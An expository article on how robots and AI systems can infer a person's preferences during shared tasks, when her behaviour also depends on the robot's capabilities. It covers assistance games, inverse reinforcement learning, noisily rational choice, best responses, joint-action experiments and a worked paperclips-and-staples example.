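# Inferring human preferences from shared tasks when behaviour also depends on the robot's capabilities

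## Preferences, capabilities and policies in a shared task

Preference inference is working out what a person wants from what she does. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence study it mostly so that machines can help people with their aims without anyone having to write those aims down in advance. Much of the theory started with a person who acts alone while a machine observes her. When the machine works alongside her, her actions also depend on what she expects it to do, which makes them harder to interpret.

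Suppose a woman and a household robot clear a table after dinner. She carries the wine glasses to the kitchen and leaves the plates and bottles to the robot. An observer trying to infer what she wants could explain this choice in several ways. She may treasure the glasses. They may instead be cheap, and she carries them because the robot drops things or because she wrongly believes it does. She may enjoy carrying them, or she may have just picked up whatever was nearest.

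*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case. Participants cleared a table with a robot that could handle every object on it, but inexperienced participants still stopped it from moving the wine glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break. The problem can also arise when the robot has no body. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) made a software partner that helps a player build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which house the player has in mind.

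### Preference, capability and policy

A *preference* is what the person values in the task, represented by a parameter θ (theta) of a reward function, which scores how well things are going. She knows θ but the robot does not. What θ contains depends on the task. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a person and a robot make office supplies, and θ is a single number between 0 and 1. Making p paperclips and q staples earns θp + (1 − θ)q, so a person with θ = 0.8 values a paperclip four times as much as a staple. Laidlaw and colleagues use a much larger θ, which describes the whole house block by block and has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. At the dinner table, θ might be how bad a broken glass would be.

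*Capability* is what the robot is able to do, including which actions it has, how often they succeed and what resources they use. In the office-supplies example, the person can make two items in any mix, while the robot can make 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. These limits don't depend on which kind the person prefers.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a mapping from states to probability distributions over actions. A state is a description of the situation at one moment. The robot and the person each have a policy.

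A robot's capability, meaning what it can do, is easily confused with its policy, meaning how it actually behaves, because people usually see only the policy. A robot with an excellent gripper may be able to carry glasses but follow a policy of leaving anything breakable alone. A guest who watches it for one evening can't tell it from a robot that would break every glass it picked up. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses a maze in which a person walks towards a target and her partner can unlock doors. Unlocking doors is the partner's capability, and its policy determines which doors it unlocks and therefore which routes are open to her. Capability matters to her because it limits the policies her partner could follow, but she plans around her own estimate of that capability, which may be wrong.

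### Two agents and one reward

The usual way to write down a shared task is a decision problem with two agents and a common reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game; later authors mostly say "assistance game". It has these parts:

- a set of states s, such as which objects are still on the table and whether any are broken;
- a set of actions Aᴴ for the human and a set Aᴿ for the robot;
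- a transition function T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that state s′ comes next when the two take actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the parameter θ that only the person observes;
- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both agents know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The task is shared because the transition function takes both the person's action and the robot's. If both reach for the same plate, it may be broken in the next state, although either could have carried it alone. The consequences of the person's action are therefore undefined unless the robot's action is also specified.

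Both agents try to maximize the same quantity, the expected discounted sum of R over the whole task, and the robot has no separate objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone's morning routine. The robot should learn that she wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee for itself.

The robot's capabilities are spread across several elements of this list. Its available actions are in Aᴿ, and their chances of success are in T. The costs of its actions have to go into R, alongside θ, so the reward combines facts about the robot with facts about her. For example, it does not separate the forty seconds the robot needs to carry a plate from how much she minds waiting that long. Because R takes both agents' actions as arguments, it can also express a wish to do the glasses herself. Kleine Büning and colleagues let the reward depend only on the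 state, so it cannot express such a wish unless the state records who did what.

Papers differ on the order in which the person and the robot act, which determines what the person can react to. In the general definition given by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, both agents choose in the same time step. In the table-clearing task of Chen and colleagues, the robot starts towards an object, and the person then decides whether to step in. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, have the person act first, so the robot sees her action before it responds. In the maze, the robot commits to a policy for a whole episode, and the person sees that policy and then plans her route, treating the robot's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment.

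Authors also differ on what the human's policy may depend on. Laidlaw and colleagues make it a function of the state and θ, for simplicity. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also let it depend on the robot's current belief about θ, because that belief affects what the robot will do next, which the human has reason to care about.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the formal version that Arora and Doshi give in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), the states, actions and transition function of a single-agent decision problem are known, but the reward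 function is not. The task is to find the reward function that best explains a record of what the agent did in which states.

The assumption that a person chose well links her recorded actions to her reward. Q(s, a; θ) is the total discounted reward that a person with preference θ can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. If she is optimal and takes action a, then Q(s, a; θ) is at least as large as Q(s, b; θ) for every other action b available to her, so any θ that violates this inequality can be ruled out.

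More than one reward usually fits a person's behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal, a difficulty that Arora and Doshi trace back to Ng and Russell's paper. Doubling every reward also leaves the person's choices unchanged. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed for this reason. It mentions two common ways to choose a reward. One is to take the reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives by the widest margin, and the other is to take the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond what the demonstrations show. Behaviour therefore underdetermines preferences even when a person acts alone, and a partner adds to the ambiguity.

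For some purposes the ambiguity does little harm. Abbeel and Ng wanted a machine to take over a task from an expert, such as driving on a highway. They prove that their algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, though they concede that it may never recover that reward. This is enough for a robot that replaces the expert, but it may not be enough for a partner, whose actions differ from hers and who should be doing the other half of the job. If the partner copied her, both would handle the glasses and neither would handle the plates. The partner needs to know enough of θ to work out what it should do with its own abilities.

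Ordinary IRL also assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption, combined with optimality, "demonstration by expert". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the person in this model "solipsistic". In the notation above, Q contains her action and her preference but nothing about a partner. Even in Arora and Doshi's example of a driver merging onto a congested freeway just behind another car, the model has only one decision-maker, and the other car is just traffic. The assumption is probably acceptable for taxi routes in a company's log, but it fits less well when a person's next move depends on whether the robot is about to pick up the same glass.

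### Noisily rational choice

People also make mistakes, and under strict optimality a single slip can eliminate the true θ for good. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recount how the field moved quickly from optimal demonstrators to noisily rational ones, who choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. The formula is

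P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; θ)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b that she could have taken in state s. The exponential turns each value into a positive weight, and the division makes the weights add up to one. Many authors call this Boltzmann rationality, after the distribution of the same form in physics.

The parameter β (beta), which is zero or larger, controls how closely her choices follow the values. In Chen and colleagues' task, the team earns 3 if the robot clears the wine glass, loses 9 if the robot fails, and gets 0 if the person takes the glass herself. If the robot succeeds nine times in ten and she knows it, leaving the glass to the robot is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, against 0 for taking it. At β = 0 the values have no effect, and she chooses at random, taking the glass half the time. At β = 1 she takes it about 14 percent of the time,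 and at β = 5 about once in eight thousand times. As β grows without limit, she takes only optimal actions, choosing evenly among them if there are several.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one reason for this curve. If a person settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best, the Boltzmann form is the maximum-entropy distribution that fits this description, meaning that it builds in the least additional structure. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to an alternative, the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which a person picks the option she values most but her valuations are randomly perturbed. It argues that inferring values accurately will take richer models of human limits than either Boltzmann or random-utility models. The Boltzmann form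 is still the default, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on learning rewards from people's comparisons of model outputs, presents it as the standard model.

With probabilities in place of strict inequalities, the observer can use Bayes' rule. The probability of θ after seeing action a is proportional to P(a | s, θ) times the prior probability of θ. Suppose the observer in the doorway thinks it equally likely that breaking a glass is worth −9 to her or, because the glasses were her grandmother's, −33. If it is −33, leaving the glass to the robot is worth 2.7 − 3.3 = −0.6, and at β = 1 she takes the glass herself about 65 percent of the time. When the observer sees her take it, his probability that the glasses are heirlooms rises from 50 to 82 percent.

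The result depends on β. With β = 0 the observer would have stayed at 50 percent, and with β = 5 he would have passed 99.9 percent. He cannot infer β directly from her choices, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that β is not identifiable without a reward that is known in advance. Many earlier studies fixed β at 1, but Ghosal and colleagues first ask people to act on a reward that the experimenter has set, then fit β to their behaviour.

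The result depends just as much on the robot, whose success rate went into every one of those values. A noisy person can still be solipsistic, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define their solipsistic human with exactly the formula above. To account for the robot, Q has to become Q(s, aᴴ; θ, πᴿ), the value of the person's action given the robot's policy πᴿ, which is how Kleine Büning and colleagues write the model. The exponential and β stay the same, but the values can change completely from one robot to the next.

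With β still at 1, consider a worse robot that succeeds seven times in ten. For a woman with ordinary glasses, who loses 9 if one breaks, leaving the glass to this robot is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 9 = −0.6. This is the same as for the woman with the heirloom and the better robot, so both women take the glass equally often. The woman with ordinary glasses and the better robot has no good reason to step in, but still does so about one time in seven. In all three cases, the observer in the doorway sees a woman carrying a glass to the kitchen. Her action depends on her preference, the robot and noise. What can he infer about her preference from the action, and what would he first need to know about the robot?

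## Why one preference leads to different actions with different robots

The woman with the ordinary glasses steps in far more often beside the worse robot than beside the better one. She minds a broken glass equally in both cases, but the glass is more likely to break if she leaves it to the worse robot.

### Best response and the induced environment

The person's *best response* to a robot is the policy πᴴ that maximises expected discounted reward when the robot follows πᴿ and her preference is θ. Because this policy depends on πᴿ, the best way for her to clear a table depends on which robot she is working with.

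To find it, she can treat the robot as part of the world. If she knows how often the robot takes each action in state s, she can average the transition function over the robot's actions:

T_πᴿ(s′ | s, aᴴ) = Σ_aᴿ πᴿ(aᴿ | s) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ).

Her own action is the only action that remains on the left-hand side. This new transition function, together with the states, her actions, the reward and the discount factor, defines an ordinary one-person decision problem, called her *induced environment*. Her best response is the optimal policy in that problem.

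Suppose only a plate and a bottle are left on the table. The woman and the robot each clear whatever they reach for, unless they reach for the same thing, in which case they get in each other's way and clear nothing. This robot goes for the plate 70 percent of the time, so the table is clear after one move with probability 0.7 if she reaches for the bottle and 0.3 if she reaches for the plate. Another robot goes for the bottle 90 percent of the time, so the probabilities become 0.1 for the bottle and 0.9 for the plate. She wants a clear table in both cases, but she should reach for the bottle with the first robot and the plate with the second.

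Kleine Büning and colleagues describe the robot in their maze task as a designer of environments, since the doors it unlocks determine the layout. The states, the human partner's actions, the reward and the discount factor are the same in every maze, and only the transitions differ. In their illustration, the target stays in the top right corner of three mazes, and the partner takes a different path to it in each. Their simulations use a larger maze of seven by seven cells, with a locked door between neighbouring cells. The robot can unlock two doors at a time before they fall shut again, while its partner steers a cart towards three rewards worth 1, 2 and 3. A partner who heads for the reward worth 1 may be doing so because the doors on the way to it are open.

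If R depends on the robot's action, for instance because a slow robot keeps her waiting, the reward needs averaging too, and the expected reward for her action changes with the robot even though θ stays the same. The averaging also assumes that the robot's action depends only on the current state. If the robot's action also depends on what she did five minutes ago, the state has to include the robot's memory, and her actions affect that memory as well as the table.

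### Dividing two jobs

Suppose she values getting the glasses to the kitchen intact at 10 and clearing the plates at 4. She and the robot each do one job. She succeeds at either job with probability 0.9. Each robot is equally good at both jobs, but some robots are better than others. If she takes the glasses, the expected total is 0.9 × 10 plus the robot's chance of success times 4. If she takes the plates, it is 0.9 × 4 plus the robot's chance of success times 10.

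| Robot's chance of success at either job | Total if she takes the glasses | Total if she takes the plates | Best response | Chance that she takes the glasses at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 3.6 + 5 = 8.6 | glasses | 92% |
| 0.9 | 9 + 3.6 = 12.6 | 3.6 + 9 = 12.6 | either | 50% |
| 0.99 | 9 + 3.96 = 12.96 | 3.6 + 9.9 = 13.5 | plates | 37% |

In every row, the glasses matter two and a half times as much to her as the plates. This gives her a reason to carry the glasses herself when the robot is clumsy and to leave them to the robot when it is very good. The last column uses the noisily rational formula, under which her behaviour changes gradually. Even with the best robot, she still takes the glasses more than a third of the time, because the wrong choice is only 0.54 worse than the right one.

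The general rule takes two lines. Write v_g and v_p for the values of the glasses and the plates, h_g and h_p for her chances of success, and r_g and r_p for the robot's. Taking the glasses is better for her when

v_g h_g + v_p r_p > v_p h_p + v_g r_g,

which rearranges to

v_g (h_g − r_g) > v_p (h_p − r_p).

For each job, she multiplies its value by her advantage over the robot, and she takes the job with the higher result. In the table, her advantage is the same for both jobs, so she takes the job worth 10 if 10(0.9 − r) > 4(0.9 − r), where r is the robot's chance of success. This holds when r is below 0.9. When r is above 0.9, both sides are negative and the inequality reverses, so she takes the job worth 4.

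When a robot's skills are uneven, a person may do best to leave the more valuable job to the robot even though she is better at it. Suppose the robot succeeds with probability 0.8 at the glasses and 0.5 at the plates, and she is better at both. Her advantage is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1 on the glasses and 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 on the plates, so she should take the plates, for an expected total of 11.6 rather than 11. This resembles comparative advantage in economics, where a country can gain by importing goods that it could make more efficiently itself.

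The rule covers a single evening. Over many evenings, the robot may improve at whatever job it does most, so it could be worth giving the robot the glasses before its current skill justifies that. *Optimizing competence in the service of collaboration* raises this problem for human teams, which can give a job to whoever is best at it now or to whoever would learn it fastest.

### Sharing a load

Some work doesn't divide into separate jobs. If the woman and the robot lift the table together, each contributes a quantity of effort. Let the load be 10, her effort h and the robot's effort r, so that 10 − h − r is the part that nobody lifts. She chooses h to minimize

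q(10 − h − r)² + h²,

where q is how much she minds the shortfall compared with her own effort. Because both terms are squared, each additional unit of shortfall or effort bothers her more than the last. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h = q(10 − h − r), and solving for h gives

h = q(10 − r) / (1 + q).

With q = 1, she lifts 5 of the 10 units when she works alone. Beside a robot that lifts 6, she lifts 2 and leaves 2 unlifted. The robot's help therefore increases the total lifted by 3 and reduces her effort by 3. A woman with q = 4, who cares more about the result, lifts 8 alone and 3.2 beside the same robot. If the robot lifts all 10, neither woman lifts anything. An observer who overlooked the robot could easily mistake the smaller effort for indifference.

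Researchers use the same kind of formula to describe how people move. According to *Computational neurorehabilitation*, a review of models of recovery after brain injury, people adapting to unfamiliar forces minimize a weighted sum of squared error and squared effort. The error is their distance from the planned movement, which corresponds to the shortfall here. The ratio of the two weights is q.

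### When the robot adapts too

In both examples the robot's policy is fixed. If the robot also adjusts to her, her induced environment changes whenever her behaviour does. She and the robot then need a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* explains that a single optimization cannot find such a pair, because there is no static environment to optimize against, but repeated adjustment can.

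In the lifting task, suppose that q = 1 and that the robot's effort is penalised as heavily as hers. The robot's best response is then r = (10 − h)/2. She starts at 5, as she would alone, and the robot adds 2.5. She eases off to 3.75, the robot rises to 3.125, she drops to about 3.4, and their efforts converge to 3⅓ each. At that point neither can do better by changing alone, and in this task they cannot do better by changing together.

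The human and the robot can get stuck in the worse division of the two jobs. With the robot that succeeds 99 times in a hundred, the best division gives it the glasses, for a total of 13.5. Suppose the pair is used to the opposite arrangement, which earns 12.96. If only one of them switches, both do the same job and the other job stays undone, so the total cannot exceed 10. They would have to switch together to do better. A common reward therefore doesn't guarantee that they find the best arrangement, even though it removes any conflict of interest between them.

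The difficulty disappears if the robot knows the reward and commits to a policy first, and the person responds optimally. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the robot can then work out the best joint plan and carry out its own part, because the person's best response will do as well as the other part of the plan. They also show that if the person chooses noisily, there may be no single policy for the robot that is best from every starting state.

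Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) took a more practical approach in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their software robot computes the fastest joint plan, assumes that the person will follow her part of it, and replans when she does something else. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption to make about real people, but replanning limits the harm when it is wrong.

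### Dividing, compensating and preparing

In sharing out the glasses and plates, the person is *dividing the work*, adjusting which job she does. In the lifting task she is *compensating*, putting in more of the same effort when the robot puts in less. She can also adjust by *preparing the ground*, changing the situation so that the robot's action goes better.

Suppose the robot succeeds half the time at either job, but would succeed with the glasses nine times in ten if they were at the edge of the table, where its gripper can reach them. She can slide them there before she starts. If she then takes the plates, the expected total is 3.6 for the plates plus 9 for the glasses, or 12.6, minus the effort of sliding. If she doesn't slide them, her best option is to carry the glasses herself, for an expected total of 11. She should slide the glasses if she values the effort saved by not doing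 so at less than 1.6. If the robot already succeeds nine times in ten, she should leave them where they are.

The only reward from sliding the glasses comes from what the robot does next. Sliding them also changes the division of work, since the same woman now leaves the glasses to the same robot.

People routinely adjust their actions to suit each other. *Rationality in Joint Action* (Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people handing over an object turned it, chose a particular grip, or passed it at a spot that made it easier for the other person to finish the task. It also describes an observational study in which people were more likely to hold a door open the closer the person behind them was, and held it longer for two people than for one. The people behind adjusted too, speeding up to reach a door that someone was holding.

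These adjustments depend on different facts about the robot. Division depends on how its skills compare with hers across the jobs, compensation on how much it contributes, and preparation on how much its success depends on the state she leaves behind. She might therefore put the same effort into lifting with two equally strong robots but tidy much more for one than for the other. She may also act to change what the robot knows about her wishes, which only makes sense if the robot is watching and can learn.

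### Whether people take a partner's costs into account

People do not average a transition function before picking up a glass, but preference inference can still work if their actions change with the partner roughly as a best response would. At a minimum, they must take the partner's part of the work into account.

Török and colleagues tested this with a touch screen lying flat between two people. One person dragged a picture of a ball to one of two gaps in a wall, and the other dragged it from there to the goal. Barriers of different lengths made some routes longer than others, so the first person's choice of gap determined how far each of them had to move. Twelve pairs of strangers did 160 trials each without talking.

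The first person took the shortest route for the pair in 97 percent of trials when it gave her the longer half, and in 85 percent when it gave her the shorter half. Someone who wanted only to save her own effort would always have chosen the nearer gap, and someone who wanted only to spare her partner would always have taken the longer half.

She might also have ignored the partner and planned the route as if she were going to drag the ball all the way herself. The 24 people who did the task alone also mostly chose the shortest total route, in 80 percent of trials where its first half was the longer one and 88 percent where its first half was the shorter one. But when both routes were equally long, people working alone chose the nearer gap 67 percent of the time, while people with a partner took the longer half themselves 79 percent of the time. The pattern was the same in another version,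 where one person made the choice throughout and so couldn't expect her partner to return the favour. A follow-up, *Computing Joint Action Costs* (Török, Stanciu and colleagues, 2021), also concludes that partners minimize the sum of their individual costs.

Azaad and Sebanz (2025) dispute this interpretation in *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action*. In the ball task, the shorter route also takes less time, and neither person can start the next trial until both have finished. People who cared only about finishing the experiment quickly would therefore have made the same choices as people who cared about joint effort.

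To separate the two, Azaad and Sebanz had one person in each pair choose between two goals. She could drag one object to the first goal alone, or she and her partner could each drag an object to the second at the same time. Acting together doubled the pair's effort without doubling the time. The 20 participants chose the joint goal more often when it was closer, but about equally often whether it required more total dragging than the solo goal, the same amount or less. In a second experiment, with 24 participants, choices did not differ significantly depending on whether the chooser or her partner would do the solo job, which counts against the idea that people were trying to reduce their own effort.

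They then removed the extra effort of reaching a farther goal by having a single tap send the objects straight to the goal, near or far. People who tapped the objects still favoured the closer goal. Distance had no significant effect on people who tapped a separate button, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference between the two groups. Azaad and Sebanz conclude that people use distance as a rule of thumb for effort and don't calculate the actual effort for themselves and their partner.

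The criticism of the earlier experiment seems right, and that experiment cannot show that people minimize joint effort in particular. It is less clear that people never calculate. In Azaad and Sebanz's first two experiments, the average dragging times to the two goals differed by less than three tenths of a second, so people had little reason to calculate. In the ball task, trials took an average of 10.7 seconds with the longer route and about 7.6 with the shorter one, and people's choices were much more consistent. Azaad and Sebanz suggest that people may calculate more carefully when more is at stake.

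For an observer trying to infer preferences, the difference between effort and time is mostly a question of what to include in θ. Saving time is as legitimate an aim as saving effort, and a person who wants to save time will act differently with a slow robot than with a fast one. The rule of thumb of judging only by distance is a bigger problem, because someone who follows it would treat two robots in the same place alike, even if one dropped half of what it carried.

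### Whether people reason about a partner's ability

The people in these experiments had partners about as capable as themselves. In *Collaborative decision making is grounded in representations of other people's competence*, Xiang, Vélez and Gershman (2023) studied how people reason about partners of different strengths. Across three experiments with 249 participants, they asked people to predict whether a joint effort would succeed, set incentives for a team, and choose whom to recruit.

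In the prediction task, participants watched pairs of cartoon contestants try to lift a heavy box, twice separately and then together. They knew that lifting it at full effort took a strength of 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Zimmerman (2025), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman (2023, JEP:G)*, repeated the experiment with 50 new participants. When both contestants had failed twice alone, participants still gave them an average 43 percent chance of lifting the box together. The estimates generally rose with the number of earlier successes, as in the original experiment.

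Xiang and colleagues compared three accounts of how participants thought the contestants would decide how hard to try, which Zimmerman (2025) summarizes in *Thinking About Collaborators*. A *solitary* contestant expects no help and tries as hard as she would alone. A *compensatory* contestant expects her partner to give full effort and adds only the effort still needed. A *joint* contestant works out how much effort each of them will give, knowing that her partner is doing the same.

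The first two accounts make poor predictions, one for weak pairs and the other for strong pairs. If a contestant knows she is too weak to lift the box alone and plans as though she were alone, she has no reason to try, so two weak contestants should fail. If two strong contestants each expect the other to do all the work, neither lifts the box. Only the joint account predicted both that participants would give weak pairs some chance of success and that their estimates would generally rise for stronger pairs. It is also the only one of the three in which each contestant's effort is a best response to what her partner will actually do.

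The participants only watched, though, which Zimmerman lists among the limits of the task. The experiment shows that people can reason about how ability and effort combine, but not that they do so while lifting something, when they have less time to think and their arms are getting tired.

### Effort beside an assisting robot

Emken and colleagues (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, had ten healthy people walk on a treadmill while a robotic device pushed their legs upwards in mid-step. At first they stepped abnormally high, but their steps gradually returned towards normal as they learned to counter the push. When the device unexpectedly stopped pushing, their steps became abnormal again for a while because they had adapted their movements to an environment that included the robot.

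Emken and colleagues explain this kind of adjustment as a trade-off between error and effort. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes their model, in which the walker sets the muscle force for each step using the force and error of the previous step. The walker therefore doesn't have to work out the best response in advance.

People also do less when a robot does more, which rehabilitation researchers call slacking. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error is small. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes a robot that learned how much help each stroke patient needed with reaching movements. The patients let it do most of the work of lifting their arms. The researchers then added a "forgetting" term that made the robot reduce its force whenever the error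 was small. The patients put in more effort, and the error increased only slightly.

The shared-load formula gives a similar result. Suppose the robot adds force after each attempt in proportion to the shortfall. With q = 1, the person always leaves some shortfall, so the robot keeps adding force until it carries the whole load of 10 and she carries nothing. If the robot instead keeps only 90 percent of its force from one attempt to the next and adds a fifth of the shortfall, they settle where the robot gives 5 and she gives 2.5, with 2.5 unlifted. Her effort always equals q times the shortfall, so a person with a high q would give much more for the same shortfall. The small increase in the patients' error would therefore fit people who cared about making the movement well and still let the robot do it for them.

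Lower motivation is another possible explanation, besides weighing error against effort. In *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, too much help makes the task less challenging, which reduces motivation and, in turn, effort. Under both explanations, people do less when the robot does more, but the explanations differ on whether q stays the same. If easy tasks bore people, the robot may be changing how much they care as well as how much they need to do. The slacking studies don't settle whether q changes. This matters for inference because an observer needs a fixed θ to combine evidence from different robots.

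### Noise and practice

The shared-load formula gives a single best effort, but people's behaviour scatters around it. Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions*, tested whether this scatter depends on how strongly each action is penalised. Two people sat side by side, each pushing a robotic handle towards a target. The sideways positions of both handles determined how hard each handle resisted. The forces followed a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by "defecting" whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

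The experiment had three versions of the game, and in all of them the only Nash equilibrium was for both players to defect. The versions differed in how much extra force the first player felt if she didn't defect, while the second player's forces stayed the same. If people gave exact best responses, their behaviour should have been the same in every version. If they were noisily rational, the first player should have defected more consistently when not defecting meant feeling more force. The first player's behaviour did change significantly in this way across the versions, and the second player's did not change significantly.

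A model in which both players make Boltzmann choices fitted these results, and it fitted better when it included where players tended to start. The players did not share a reward, so the experiment did not test cooperation. It does support the last column of the glasses-and-plates table, where the woman's choices change gradually with what is at stake.

It also shows how people can respond to a partner without calculating. At the start of each block of 40 trials, players chose the two options equally often, then moved towards defecting over about the next ten trials. A simulated pair that learned by trial and error, repeating whatever had worked, produced the same pattern of learning curves. Learning this way requires a partner who behaves consistently for long enough. On the first evening with a new robot, a person has only her expectations to go on, and they may be wrong.

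Players who learn this way each adjust only what they control. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) found in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* that two players in similar games mostly ended up at the Nash equilibrium, while one person playing both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution. Two people with a common reward have no motive to defect, but they can still settle into a poor division of work because neither can change it alone.

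Liu and colleagues came closest to giving the same person the same task with different robots. Participants moved an on-screen avatar and worked with a software robot to complete five or six small tasks as quickly as possible. Some tasks needed both of them at once. Every participant saw each of the 15 layouts three times, once with each of three robots. One robot kept to its original plan unless it became unworkable, one replanned when the participant reached a task, and one predicted where she was going and replanned while she was still moving.

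With the predictive robot, teams finished faster and the robot completed a larger share of the tasks. Participants noticed the differences and preferred a robot that adapted to them. The robot's larger share doesn't by itself show that people chose their own tasks differently, since a robot that avoids duplicating work will get more done even if its partner changes nothing. Liu and colleagues designed the layouts using a model in which people tend to pick the nearest task, whatever the robot is doing.

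The predictive robot also gives the person a new reason to change her path. In one version, it worked out her next goal from her movements alone, so the first part of her path affected where the robot went. If she wanted its help with a distant task, she had a reason to set off in a direction that made her goal clear.

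## When a person acts to inform the robot

A woman who sets off in a direction that makes her goal clear may lose a second or two, but the robot can start helping her sooner. Her action changes both the state of the task and the robot's belief about θ, which determines what the robot does next. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, includes both effects. Because she and the robot share one reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the reward function has no term for teaching or learning.

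### Paperclips and staples

Their office-supplies example is small enough to solve by hand. The woman moves first and can make (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0), where the first number counts paperclips and the second counts staples. The robot sees what she made and then makes (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0), and the game ends. The reward is θp + (1 − θ)q, where p and q are the total numbers of paperclips and staples the two of them made. At the start, the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

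If she were alone, two staples would be worth 2(1 − θ) to her, two paperclips would be worth 2θ, and one of each would be worth 1. She would make two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. Making one of each would be as good only when θ is exactly 0.5, because all three options are then worth 1.

Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with nothing more to learn should act as though θ equalled its mean given what the robot has seen. After (0, 2), the robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 on average and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. After (2, 0), it makes 90 paperclips for the same reason. After (1, 1), it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because these are worth 50 while 90 of either kind are worth only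 45.

If she knows all this, she can work out the total that follows from each of her actions:

- (0, 2) leads to (0, 90), for a total of 92(1 − θ);
- (1, 1) leads to (50, 50), for a total of 51;
- (2, 0) leads to (90, 0), for a total of 92θ.

Making one of each is best when 51 exceeds both other totals. It exceeds 92(1 − θ) when θ is above 41/92, and 92θ when θ is below 51/92, so she should make one of each when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

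For example, a woman with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If she makes one of each instead of two staples, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

When she behaves like this, two staples imply that θ is below 0.446 and one of each implies that it is near the middle, so the robot's existing policy is still its best response. Her policy is also a best response to the robot's. The average benefit is small because few values of θ lie in the middle range. Across all values, the expected total rises only from 69 to about 69.3.

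### Robots with other capabilities

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only this robot. The variations below are not theirs, but they need only the same arithmetic. Let the robot choose between (0, N), (m, m) and (N, 0), with m between N/2 and N. If it answers her in kind, as before, one of each leads to a total of m + 1, and two of one kind lead to (N + 2)(1 − θ) or (N + 2)θ. She should make one of each when θ is between 1 − k and k, where

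k = (m + 1) / (N + 2).

With N = 90 and m = 80, the range runs from 11/92 to 81/92. With m = 40, a balanced batch is never the best option, because for any θ, 90 of one kind or the other is worth at least 45. She then has no reason to ask for one and behaves as if she were alone.

| Partner | Her action at θ = 0.49 | Her action at θ = 0.3 | What (1, 1) reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | θ is 0.5 |
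| Robot that can make (40, 40) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | θ is 0.5 |
| Robot that can make (50, 50) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | θ is between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Robot that can make (80, 80) and expects signals | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | θ is between 0.12 and 0.88 |
| Robot that can make (80, 80) and assumes she acts as if alone | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | θ is 0.5 |

The woman with θ = 0.3 values a staple more than twice as much as a paperclip. She still makes one of each for the robot in the fourth row, because 80 of each are worth more to her than 90 staples. With this robot, making one of each therefore reveals little about θ, but making two staples reveals more than before, since she does so only if θ is below 0.12. The robot can learn from her actions only which batch to make.

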